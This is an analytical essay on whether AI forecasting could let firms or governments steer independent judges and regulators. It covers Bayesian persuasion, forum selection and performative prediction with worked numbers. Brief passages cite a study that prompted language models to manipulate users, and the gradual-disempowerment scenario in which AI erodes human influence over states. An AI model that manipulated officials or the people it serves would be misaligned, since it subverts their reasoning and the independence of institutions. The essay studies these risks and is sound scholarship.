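# Whether AI can predict and direct human behaviour well enough to undermine independent regulators and courts

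## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Courts settle disputes, and regulators write and enforce rules for banks, drug makers, power companies and other businesses. In most democracies both are independent institutions, which means the law protects their decisions from direction by the government that funds them and by anyone with a stake in the result.

Some writers fear that artificial intelligence could make the legal protections for independent regulators and courts worthless without anyone repealing them. They argue that AI systems trained on records of what people do, write and buy can forecast what a particular person will do next, and that anyone with that forecast can look for the argument, offer or moment that will sway the person's choice. They conclude that this applies to judges and commissioners too, so a company or government with good enough models could get the rulings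 it wants from bodies that still hold hearings, publish decisions and look independent.

A group at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence expects language models to "anticipate and steer" their users. Jonnie Penn, a historian there, gave elections, the press and market competition as examples of what is at risk, according to Varsity's *AI could manipulate decision-making processes, Cambridge researcher says*. Penn's examples do not include courts or regulators, and extending the concern to them requires further argument.

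### The links in the chain

The fear bundles five claims, and each can be false while the rest hold.

1. A model predicts what a particular individual will do, and does it better than a simple rule that ignores the individual.
2. The prediction reveals something that would change the choice.
3. Someone is in a position to deliver that change.
4. The person is an official, or is someone who moves an official.
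5. Enough decisions shift that the institution no longer decides independently.

A prediction here is a stated probability or best guess about what a particular person will do, which someone then checks against what the person did. Older systems make predictions from statistical patterns in records such as tax files or past rulings. Newer systems, usually called digital twins, give a language model data about one real person and ask it to answer or choose as that person would.

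An accurate forecast of someone's behaviour may not provide a way to change it. A model can predict that a certain judge will deny bail in a burglary case, because the judge nearly always does, without identifying anything that would change the judge's mind. *The dark side of artificial intelligence* (2022), a post by Petropoulos for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes a different case, in which a shopping platform detects the moments when a user buys on impulse and advertises poor products just then. This forecast identifies when an advertisement is likely to work, and the platform also controls the screen on which it appears. A company with a case before a court has no such control over what the judge sees.

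Going from influencing the public to influencing officials is a large step, because officials have training, staff, colleagues and rules of procedure that shoppers lack. Officials could also be influenced indirectly, through the minister who appoints commissioners or the voters who elect judges in some places, and these people may be easier to influence. Influencing one official may not change an institution's decision, since a majority on a five-member commission takes three votes and a trial judge's ruling can be overturned on appeal.

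These claims call for different kinds of evidence. Comparing forecasts with what people did shows only whether a model can predict behaviour. Randomised experiments can show that a message or an offer changed a choice, though the subjects are usually members of the public with little at stake. Commercial systems involve real users and real money, but outsiders seldom learn what would have happened without them. Cases from courts and agencies involve judges and regulators themselves, but such cases are few and skewed towards influence clumsy enough for somebody to notice.

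### Steering, persuasion and manipulation

Steering is the broadest term for influence. It means changing what a person does in a direction someone else has chosen, by whatever method. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines narrower terms, including persuasion, which it describes as any influence aimed at changing a belief or a behaviour. Read strictly, that definition would include bribes and locked doors, so it helps to limit the word to influence by communication, honest or not.

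Rational persuasion is the benign sort. The persuader's aims are open, and the target gets facts, reasons and evidence and can weigh them. Manipulation gets round the target's reasoning instead, by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Nudging alters the setting in which someone chooses, for instance by changing which option on a form is the default. Coercion forcibly restricts the options. (Akbulut and colleagues also use the word "steering", but for the instructions they gave their model, so "explicit steering" in their results describes a prompt telling the model to use manipulative tactics.)

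One forecast can serve several of these. A lawyer who learns that a judge cares about the exact wording of statutes, and writes the brief accordingly, is personalising an argument, which means fitting it to data about its recipient. Lawyers have always done this, and nobody objects. It becomes manipulation if the lawyer learns that the judge skims long filings late in the day and submits a long, misleading one then.

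Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it subverts the target's ability to deliberate. It causes outcome harm only if it works and the resulting change goes against the target's own interests. The outcome test suits patients or savers but fits judges badly, because manipulating a judge may harm the losing party and the public without harming the judge. The process test fits judges better because independence concerns how a decision is made, so a ruling obtained by manipulation is a failure of independence even when the ruling is right.

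### What makes a court or regulator independent

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2026) describes autonomy as what protects professional judgement and insulates an institution from undue influence. In practice, a few legal rules provide this insulation. Secure tenure lets judges rule against the government without losing their jobs. Federal judges in the United States serve during good behaviour, and judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve a single twelve-year term, so neither group needs to seek reappointment. A protected budget guards against slower pressure through funding. Congress may not cut a sitting federal judge's pay, and the Federal Reserve covers its costs from its own income. Appointment rules divide the choice among several people or bodies, or stagger terms so that no one government fills every seat.

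Bans on private contact stop one side from talking to the decision-maker without the other's knowledge. American law applies such a ban to agencies' formal hearings but not to most ordinary rule-making, where companies can and do meet officials. Finally, duties to give reasons require the decision-maker to publish grounds that the losing side and an appeal court can scrutinise.

These rules predate machine learning and cover its uses unevenly. Tenure and a secure budget remove threats and rewards, including any chosen with a computer's help, but they don't protect against an argument that fits a judge's blind spot. The ban on private contact closes the most obvious channel for a personalised message. Lawyers can still tailor a filed brief to one judge, though the other side can read and answer it. Published reasons expose rulings that make no legal sense, but they also provide data for training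 a model to predict the judge's rulings.

There are four ways to defeat an independent institution. The direct way is to influence the decision-maker through persuasion, manipulation, favours or threats. This can lead to capture, a regulator's lasting bias towards the interests of those it regulates.

Choosing the decision-maker does not require influencing any judge. A government can appoint people whose votes it can forecast. A litigant can practise forum selection, which means bringing a case where it is most likely to succeed. Lawyers call this judge shopping when the aim is to get a particular judge. Suppose a model puts the chance of winning at 60% before one judge and 45% before another. Filing in the first judge's courthouse rather than the second's then raises the predicted chance of winning by 15 percentage points. Accurate prediction is nearly enough by itself, provided the rules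 let the litigant choose where to file.

A third way is to shape the information that officials receive, which comes from filings, staff memos, expert reports, public comments and, increasingly, AI. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders point out in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that judges in several countries already consult AI while working on cases, and may have no duty to disclose it. They are open to independent judges choosing their own tools, but worry about a single dominant product, built and run by a big technology company, being used throughout the judiciary. A slant in such a product could reach many courtrooms at once without anyone having to predict what any judge would do.

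Evasion makes a regulator or court less effective without influencing its officials, who remain independent. A firm that can forecast which breaches a regulator will pursue can commit the others, and a firm that foresees an unfavourable ruling can settle before the court sets a precedent.

A judge who faithfully applies a clear statute is easy to forecast, so a model may predict rulings accurately only because the law is clear. Hartzog and Silbey count predictability among the things that make legal institutions legitimate. Evidence against independence would instead be similar cases decided differently depending on which side had the better means of steering the decision.

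### Who fears this and who doubts it

The best-known account of prediction as power comes from Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School. *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (Zuboff, 2019) begins with Google's advertising business. In her account, firms collect more data on behaviour than their services need, turn the surplus into "prediction products", and sell these to businesses that bet on what users will do. Competition pushes firms to collect more data, then more varied and intimate data, and finally to intervene in behaviour, because the surest way to predict it is to shape it. Zuboff calls the result instrumentarian power, which modifies what people do without regard to what they mean or believe.

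If that is right, a platform's forecasting record overstates how well the platform understands people, because it causes some of the behaviour it forecasts. Zuboff's evidence that platforms can shape behaviour includes statements by engineers and data scientists in the business, who have reason to exaggerate what their products can do. Her examples involve shoppers, drivers and Pokémon Go players. Zuboff's later article *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022) extends the argument to institutions and presents surveillance capitalism and democracy as rival orders.

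The argument made by Hartzog and Silbey, both law professors at Boston University, requires much less capable AI. They think that AI harms institutions through ordinary use, because people lose expertise when they hand over tasks, automated decisions remove the points at which someone might stop and object, and workers deal with one another less. In one of their imagined cases, a judge imposes a sentence well above the prosecutor's recommendation because an AI system calculated the best length by a method that nobody can explain. No outsider steers the judge in this case. Hartzog and Silbey agree with the sceptics that predictive AI does not work, but proof that machines forecast people badly would not reassure them, because it would mean that courts were relying on a bad tool.

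Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, answered Hartzog and Silbey by asking "compared to what?" Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for Jotwell in April 2026, explains Perlman's point that they describe how institutions are supposed to work, while real institutions have flaws that some AI tools might ease and others worsen. Horwitz finds the reply somewhat beside the point but draws from it the related lesson that trust in institutions and commitment to their rules were falling before AI arrived.

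Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) look further ahead in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that states serve their citizens tolerably well partly because citizens vote, and perhaps more because states need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rentier states, which live off oil and similar revenue, need their people less and can govern with less regard for them. AI that replaces human labour and judgement would reduce this need everywhere. In the legal system, for example, AI might draft, interpret and apply the law until people could no longer understand it. Officials would lose influence because the state stopped needing them, whether or not anyone could direct their behaviour. Prediction matters in this scenario mainly for controlling crowds, because a state that can forecast unrest can stop it before it puts pressure on anyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026),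 a critique of this scenario and a similar one, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption that such accounts share.

The sceptics dispute an earlier step in the argument, that AI can predict what people will do. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), call the progress of generative AI, which produces text and images, genuine and remarkable. They are far more critical of predictive AI, which is supposed to forecast whether a defendant will reoffend or an applicant will do well in a job. As Hartzog and Silbey summarise the book, such forecasts are good only "if nothing else changes", and acting on a forecast is itself a change. On their site, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that they drew seven objections from more than 100 papers and found that all seven applied to each of eight uses of AI to make decisions about individuals. Narayanan also said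 in Princeton University's *AI hope versus hype* (2023) that AI was not getting better at predicting the future. That judgement is three years old, and newer tests can overturn it. It may also be easier to predict how a judge with a thousand published rulings will vote on another motion of a familiar type than whether a teenager will commit a crime in ten years, which depends on a great many accidents.

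Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, objects that the fair comparison is with human judgement, which is also inconsistent and biased. The human comparison matters for steering too, because trial lawyers and lobbyists have always been paid partly for knowing their judges and commissioners. AI adds power to the extent that it steers officials better than they do, or does similar work so cheaply that many more people can buy it.

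In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organisation CNRS, argues that people do not believe whatever they hear, even from prestigious or charismatic speakers, and that mass persuasion is very difficult, according to a summary by the podcast 80,000 Hours. Mercier's evidence ranges from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns, according to the University of New England's notice for a talk by Mercier. A review on the blog Traditions of Conflict quotes Mercier's claim that changing people's minds against their existing views takes long-standing trust, demonstrated expertise and sound arguments. The reviewer accepts that people resist new ideas by default but thinks Mercier underrates deception by people with something to gain.

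Propaganda and campaigns send much the same message to millions of strangers. A regulated company deals with the same few officials for years, employs experts those officials respect, and can afford good arguments. The company may well meet Mercier's conditions, so the book is better evidence that voters are hard to manipulate en masse than that a regulator is hard to influence.

### How to read the scores

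The most familiar measure in prediction studies is accuracy, the share of guesses that turn out right. It means little without a baseline, which is the accuracy of a simple rule that ignores individual differences. If 100 of 1,000 families face eviction in a given year, a rule that always guesses "no" is 90% accurate, but it can't tell which families are at risk. Similarly, a forecaster who reports 70% accuracy on a court that reverses 70% of the decisions it reviews may have learned nothing about what distinguishes one case from another.

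Now suppose that a model labels 100 of the 1,000 families as high-risk, and that 40 of these face eviction, compared with 60 of the other 900. The high-risk group has four times the average risk. But "no" is still the better guess for each family in it, so the model's best guesses are 90% accurate, the same as guessing "no" for every family without a model. Predicting eviction for all 100 would lower the accuracy to 88%. Scores that use the model's stated probabilities do reflect its ability to identify families at higher risk.

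| Forecast for the 1,000 families | Accuracy of best guess | R² | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every family | 90% | −0.11 | minus infinity |
| 10% for every family | 90% | 0 | −0.325 |
| 40% for the 100 high-risk families, 6.7% for the rest | 90% | 0.11 | −0.288 |

R², or variance explained, measures how much smaller the squared errors are than those from predicting the average for everybody:

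R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the forecast) ÷ (sum of squared errors of the average)

If an eviction counts as 1 and no eviction as 0, predicting 10% for everyone gives squared errors that add up to 90. The model's add up to 80, so its R² is 1 − 80/90, or about 0.11. A perfect forecast scores 1. On new data a forecast can score below zero, which means that predicting the average would have been more accurate. An R² of 0.11 is weak for predicting what will happen to any one family, but it is quite useful to a landlord or charity deciding which 100 homes to visit.

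Log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a forecast gave to what actually happened in each case. Values closer to zero are better. Converting the table's averages back from logarithms gives a typical probability for the true outcome of 72% under the 10% forecast and 75% under the model. The penalty for false certainty has no limit, so a forecaster who calls an event impossible scores minus infinity if it happens, however good the other forecasts were.

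All of these scores must be calculated on cases that the model did not see in training. Kapoor told NDTV that the developers of some civil war prediction models had tested them on their training data. Once Kapoor's team corrected the errors, the models did no better than methods political scientists had used for 20 years.

People are also inconsistent, which limits how well anyone can predict them. Researchers estimate this limit, called the test-retest ceiling, by asking the same people the same questions twice. If their second answers match their first 80% of the time, a model that matches 68% has reached 85% of the ceiling (0.68 ÷ 0.80). The ceiling is a practical guide, and a model can exceed it. If someone answers "yes" at random 90% of the time, their two answers will match 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time. The ceiling is hard to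 estimate for judges, because courts do not try the same case twice to check whether the judge is consistent.

Experiments on steering usually measure change by the percentage-point effect, which is the share of people who act in the treated group minus the share who act in the control group. If 30% of the control group signs a petition and 34% of the treated group does, the effect is 4 percentage points, which could also be reported as a 13% increase. Zuboff quotes the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, who thought it notable to make even 5% of people do something they otherwise would not have done. With a million customers, that is 50,000 people. For a company with one licence application before one regulator, an effect of the same size would raise an even chance of approval to 55%. A company with hundreds of cases a year is closer to the drugstore's position, because the effect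 would add up across cases.

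## Theory: when predicting a decision gives power over it

Predicting someone's decision helps a forecaster steer it only if the prediction changes what the forecaster does, and only if that changes the decision. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models the case in which one person controls the evidence on which another decides. In its main example, a prosecutor doubles the conviction rate by choosing how to gather evidence, even though the judge reasons perfectly, knows that the prosecutor wants convictions and knows how the evidence is gathered.

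### A prosecutor who chooses the tests

In their example, the judge and the prosecutor both start with a prior (an initial probability) of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and so convicts if the probability of guilt reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. By law, the prosecutor may decide whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but must report the results honestly.

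If 30 of 100 such defendants are guilty, the judge acquits everyone when there is no evidence, because each defendant is more likely innocent than guilty. If the investigation always finds the truth, the judge convicts the 30 who are guilty.

The prosecutor can win more convictions with a less exact investigation. To teach the example, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses an intermediate step in which all 30 guilty defendants and 10 of the 70 innocent ones test positive. A defendant who tests positive is then guilty with probability 3/4, so the judge still convicts all 40. The prosecutor can keep adding innocent people to the positive group until they make up half of it, when 30 of the 70, or 3/7, test positive. The judge then convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

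If q is the share of innocent people who test positive, Bayes' rule gives the probability of guilt after a positive result:

P(guilty | positive) = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7q)

With q = 3/7 this is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, exactly the 0.5 that the judge requires. The model assumes that the judge settles ties in the prosecutor's favour. A negative result means the defendant is innocent, since every guilty person tests positive. The judge therefore puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, which averages to the original 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that having to match this original average is the only limit that rational reasoning puts on the persuader. The prosecutor can't make the judge more suspicious on average, but can maximise the share of cases that reach the 0.5 needed to convict.

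The evidence makes no difference by the judge's own standard, which is the number of correct verdicts. Acquitting everyone gets 70 cases out of 100 right. Following the prosecutor's evidence also gets 70 right, with 40 innocent people acquitted and 30 guilty people convicted. But the 30 mistakes are now innocent people sent to prison instead of guilty people set free. The prosecutor did this without lying or exploiting a bias, so it isn't manipulation in the sense defined earlier, and the judge has no faulty reasoning to correct.

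*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) attributes the 60% to the prosecutor's ability to commit in advance to a test with a random element. The prosecutor must also report the result honestly, because a prosecutor free to announce any result would announce guilt every time, and the judge would learn to ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow think the commitment assumption fits criminal courts reasonably well because the US Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. They also point to drug trials, whose designs companies must submit to the Food and Drug Administration in advance. Another of their proofs shows that persuaders who cannot commit in this way do no better, so 60% is the most that any communication could achieve with this judge.

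The gain also depends on the judge having only two options. Kamenica and Gentzkow also describe a lobbyist who pays for a study to influence a politician, who can set a policy anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. The politician picks the level that the evidence suggests is best on average. No study can shift a rational person's beliefs on average, so no study can shift the average policy. A lobbyist who simply wants a higher number therefore gains nothing by slanting the research. Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbyist instead wants a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed extreme. This lobbyist pays for a fully revealing study if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and prefers no study if it has less.

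Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that industry-funded studies tend to favour industry. They suggest this may be because the audience is not fully rational, the funders can distort results afterwards, or the real pay-offs differ from those in the model. The comparison implies that there is more scope for this kind of persuasion when a regulator grants or refuses a licence than when it can set a price cap at any level.

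### What it is worth to know the judge

The prosecutor's design works only if the prosecutor knows what probability of guilt the judge requires to convict. Suppose the judge requires 0.6. A positive result from the original investigation raises the judge's estimate only to 0.5, so the judge acquits all 100 defendants, and the prosecutor would have done better with an investigation that found the truth. An investigation designed for 0.6 gives a positive result for all 30 guilty defendants and 20 of the 70 innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 50.

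If a judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least t, where t is at least 0.3, the best design gives a positive result for a fraction 0.3(1 − t) ÷ (0.7t) of innocent defendants. The judge then convicts a fraction 0.3 ÷ t of all defendants.

| Probability of guilt the judge requires | Share of the innocent who test positive | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted |
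|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3/7 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 2/7 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1/7 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1/21 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

A prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's threshold can design the evidence for the highest likely one. Suppose thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 are equally likely. The design built for 0.5 brings either 60 convictions or none, an average of 30. The design built for 0.6 brings 50 either way, because a judge who convicts at 0.5 also convicts at 0.6. A prosecutor who could forecast the threshold perfectly would always choose the right design and average 55. Control over the evidence therefore adds 20 convictions to the 30 that honest evidence would bring, and knowing the threshold adds only 5 more.

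An imperfect forecast may add nothing. If a model identifies the threshold correctly 80% of the time and its forecast is 0.5, the bolder design yields an average of 0.8 × 60 = 48 convictions, fewer than the safe design's 50. The model helps only when its accuracy exceeds 5/6, about 83%. The required accuracy is lower when judges' thresholds differ more. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the safe design yields only 33.3 convictions, so a model helps once it is right 56% of the time. A perfect model adds about 13 convictions.

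A prosecutor may not be able to learn from past rulings what share of defendants are guilty. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor has to infer this share, the prior, from records of earlier cases. Suppose a court has convicted 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors padded their cases as far as they could, half of the people convicted were guilty and nobody acquitted was, so 20% of all defendants were guilty. If the earlier evidence instead favoured defendants as far as it could, everyone convicted was guilty and so were half of those acquitted, so 70% of all defendants were guilty. The 40% conviction rate is consistent with either share. A prosecutor who wants to be safe has to assume 20% and can then get only a quarter of the innocent convicted. Even if a model predicted this court's conviction rate perfectly, the prosecutor could still be unsure how to raise it.

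Real cases are more complicated still because they depend on many facts instead of one. Tadepalli's *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong post relating the model to persuasive AI, includes the practical objection that nobody can usually list all the possible states of the world. A persuader would then have to rely on rough guesses about which evidence matters to the judge.

Judges also have two defences in the model. One is to look for their own evidence. A positive result leaves the judge exactly undecided, so a clerk's memo that leans even slightly towards innocence would be enough for an acquittal. A prosecutor who expects such a memo has to make a positive result stronger evidence of guilt, so fewer innocent people can test positive.

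The other defence is to demand more proof. As the table shows, a higher threshold reduces the share of innocent defendants the prosecutor can get convicted. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver who could commit to choosing the persuader's worst outcome whenever any doubt remained would force full disclosure. No court could follow that rule, since some doubt nearly always remains. But a binding legal standard of proof has part of the same effect, even if the prosecutor can predict the judge perfectly.

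### Hearing both sides

Now suppose the defence can order tests as well as the prosecutor. Half of the 60 people with a positive result are guilty. The defence could choose a test that proves the guilt of just one of them and reveals nothing about the rest. Only 29 of the remaining 59 are guilty, or 49%, so the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor would then want another test to separate some of the innocent from those 59, so that at least half of the rest were guilty and the judge would convict them. One side or the other has a reason to test further as long as guilt remains uncertain, so they stop only when the judge knows who is guilty and convicts only those 30 people.

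*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows more generally that greater competition between persuaders tends to increase the information they reveal. This is a good argument for hearing both sides, even if neither is inclined to be honest and the judge is bad at spotting tricks. But it assumes that each side can run any test it likes, including one that builds on the other side's results. A regulated company often holds the only detailed data on its own product, so a consumer group may be unable to retest anything. Private meetings between companies and officials cause a similar problem, because a rival can't answer evidence it never sees.

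Competition is weaker when each persuader can reveal facts only about itself, as when several companies apply for one licence. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models rivals who disclose information about the quality of their own proposals. Each discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but disclosure is complete only in the limit of infinitely many rivals, so two or three applicants would still withhold some information.

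The laboratory experiment in *Competition in Persuasion* (2021) also supports a partial effect. Two senders together revealed more than a single sender did, and the first of the two used a noisy signal less. The receiver used information from both and earned more. But the senders did not disclose everything, as the theory predicted they would, so a judge who hears two well-resourced sides may still get incomplete information.

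### Choosing the judge instead of persuading one

Kamenica (2019) sorts the ways of influencing behaviour into changing people's incentives, making an action easier and providing information, but forum selection fits none of these categories.

Suppose two judges handle the same kind of request, and one grants 35% of them while the other grants 65%. If the court assigns cases at random, half the requests go to each judge and the overall chance of success is 50%. A litigant who can choose freely and knows both records files with the second judge every time and wins 65%. Now suppose the litigant relies on a model that identifies the more generous judge three times in four. The chance of success is then

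0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 35% = 57.5%

Neither judge has changed their mind. A company with 200 such requests a year would win 100 under random assignment, 115 with the imperfect model and 130 with perfect knowledge.

Weak models are more useful to the litigant than they were to the prosecutor. If the model picks the right judge with probability a, the litigant's chance of success is 50% + 30% × (2a − 1) ÷ 2, so any accuracy above 50% helps. The prosecutor's model had to be right five times in six to be worth using, because a design aimed at the wrong judge lost everything, whereas a litigant who picks the wrong judge still wins 35% of the time.

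The two success rates must come from similar requests. If the second judge grants more only because that judge receives stronger requests, moving a weak one there gains nothing. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because it gives both judges a similar mix of cases over time. The resulting data are good for ranking judges, but random assignment also stops litigants from choosing their judge, which is what would make the ranking useful. Where filing rules let litigants choose, they do go judge shopping.

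Prediction keeps some value even under random assignment, because litigants can act after they learn the judge's name. Suppose the company settles or withdraws the 100 requests that go to the strict judge and pursues the other 100. It wins 65, so the published record shows a 65% success rate, when the rate would have been about 50% if the company had pursued all 200. The company gives up about 35 wins before the strict judge, so the tactic suits a litigant who cares more about precedent than about each case.

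A government filling a judicial vacancy makes much the same calculation as a litigant choosing a judge, except that its choice affects many years of cases. It also has more candidates to choose from, although new candidates may have few rulings on which to base a prediction.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the examples above, the forecast stays with the person who uses it, but many forecasts lead to actions that affect the people they describe. A school that predicts which pupils will drop out may give those pupils extra help that keeps some of them in school. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that shape their own outcomes, following a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020.

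The framework describes a model by its settings, θ. Deploying the model leads people to behave in some way, and D(θ) stands for the data that result. The loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model does on one piece of data z. Two models can then enter the calculation, one that produced the data and one whose forecasts somebody is scoring:

R(φ, θ) = the average of ℓ(θ; z) over data drawn from D(φ)

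R measures the error of a model θ on data from a world in which a model φ is in use. A model's performative risk, PR(θ) = R(θ, θ), is its error on data from the world that its own use helps to create.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, sets out two goals a forecaster might pursue. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from using θ. This means R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ, θ′) for every alternative θ′, where R(θ, θ′) is the expected loss of θ′ on that data. A model θ is performatively optimal if no alternative would do better on the data that results from using the alternative instead, so that R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ′, θ′) for every θ′.

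Perdomo gives an example of a forecaster who is very nearly stable but predicts poorly. Somebody publishes a probability p that an event will happen. If p is 0.5 or less, the true probability becomes p + 0.01, and if p is higher, it becomes p − 0.01. A forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a number barely above it will be right on average. No fixed alternative would fit the resulting data much better, which makes this forecaster very nearly stable. But the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their average squared error is about 0.25. Publishing 0 would reduce the error to 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time. Publishing 1 would do equally well by making the event almost certain.

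A forecaster who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to steer people's behaviour, in whichever direction makes it easier to predict. This is the mathematical version of Zuboff's claim that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. The usual comparison with a baseline wouldn't expose the steering, because after the forecast of 0, a rule that always guesses "no" is right 99% of the time, the same as the forecaster. To discover that the forecast had caused the outcome, an investigator would have to know what people would have done under a different forecast.

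Forecasts about courts could change the outcomes they predict without affecting any judge's thinking. Suppose a widely used service rates a judge as hostile to a certain kind of claim. Lawyers with strong claims of that kind file elsewhere if they can, so the judge receives mostly weak ones and rejects them. Those rejections confirm the rating in the service's next round of data, even though the judge has applied the same standard throughout.

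### How far a platform can move its users

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, use the framework to separate two ways in which a firm can improve its predictions. They write a model's performative risk as

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

Here φ is the model the firm used before. The first term is the new model's error on existing data, and the firm reduces it by learning. The bracketed term is the change in error caused by people behaving differently under the new model, and the firm reduces it by steering. For example, a video platform learns by working out what viewers like, and steers by rewarding creators for making more uniform videos, whose audiences are easier to predict.

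Performative power measures how much room a firm has for steering:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the group of people who use the service, and the sum runs over each person u in it. F is the set of actions the firm could take, such as deploying a different ranking system. z(u) is the person's current data, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. dist measures how far apart the two are, E is the average over chance, and "sup" is the largest value that any action can reach or approach. P is therefore how far the firm could move its users on average with the most disruptive action available.

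Suppose a new ranking would lead half of a platform's viewers to watch ten more minutes of political video a day and the other half to watch four minutes less. Viewing time would change by an average of seven minutes in either direction, and if no other ranking would change it more, P is seven. Average viewing would rise by only three minutes, because the decreases offset some of the increases. So P can be large even when the firm has little ability to move people in the direction it wants. Steering, as defined earlier, requires a chosen direction, so P is better read as a limit on steering.

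Hardt and colleagues prove that P limits how much accuracy a firm can gain by steering behaviour, provided that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the loss. A firm with almost no performative power can't do better than learn from the behaviour it observes. In their model of a market, a monopoly can have a great deal of power, because people will make an effort to satisfy its algorithm as long as the service is still worth having. It has the most power when it can make different decisions for different users. Competition reduces P, which can fall to zero with just two firms offering perfect substitutes.

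An outsider can estimate P without understanding the firm's business. P measures the effect of the most disruptive action the firm could take, so it is at least as large as the measured effect of any one action. Hardt and colleagues propose using the effect of moving an item up or down a page, which platforms and researchers have often measured.

For a company with a case before a court, P is probably small. The people in U are the judges, F contains little more than the briefs and evidence that the rules allow the company to file, and the other side can reply to all of it. P is probably larger for a company that sells legal research software to the whole judiciary, because it decides which precedents each judge sees first, can vary them from judge to judge, and may have no competitor. Schneier and Sanders worry about a single dominant product, which fits the conditions under which Hardt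 and colleagues find the most power. The theory also suggests that making it easy for judges to switch to another tool would reduce this power.

However, P is an average, which makes it better suited to platforms than to institutions. An action that completely changed the votes of three commissioners would barely raise P if U contained thousands of officials, but those three votes would be enough to control a five-member commission.

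### When people react to being predicted

People who learn of a forecast can set out to defy it. According to Perdomo, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that this made accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election polls the same year.

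Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out their reasoning. P is now the published forecast and p is what then happens. People react to the forecast, so p = R(P), where R is a reaction function and not the risk in the previous formulas. A forecast is correct when R(P) = P. Suppose 80% of lawyers would file in the quicker of two courthouses if they expected no crowd, but a published forecast of crowding deters some of them, so that R(P) = 0.8 − 0.5P. A forecast of 80% would be wrong, because only 40% would then file there, but a forecast of 53.3% would be correct.

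Such a value always exists if R has no jumps and stays between 0 and 1. The outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal at some forecast in that range. But to find that forecast, the forecaster must know how everyone will react, including how far they will believe it, and Palacio-Vera points out that a forecaster may never learn this. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

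Individuals making yes-or-no decisions are harder to forecast than crowds, because a small change in the forecast can reverse their decision. Imagine a judge who grants a request whenever the published probability of a grant is below 50% and refuses it otherwise. Any single probability the forecaster publishes will be wrong. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who randomises can still match outcomes on average, however people react, but with this judge the forecasts would stay around 50% and explain none of the variation in the decisions. The judge is also very easy to steer, since anyone who wants a grant need only publish a forecast below 50%.

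Some people follow forecasts rather than defy them. Palacio-Vera models a population of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even though no correct private forecast was possible, because the announcement determines what people do. Judges who like to stay in line with their colleagues might respond this way to a trusted service that forecast how most courts would rule on a new statute, and the service's influence would then depend more on its reputation than on its skill at forecasting.

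A company trying to influence an official would usually keep its forecast private, so the official would have nothing specific to defy. Randomising works even against a secret forecast. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If a player shows heads at random 60% of the time, a good predictor will be right 60% of the time on average, but showing each side at random half the time reduces that to 50% for any predictor, however much data it has. People find it hard to behave randomly without a device such as a coin, which gives machine adversaries trained on models of people one way to exploit them.

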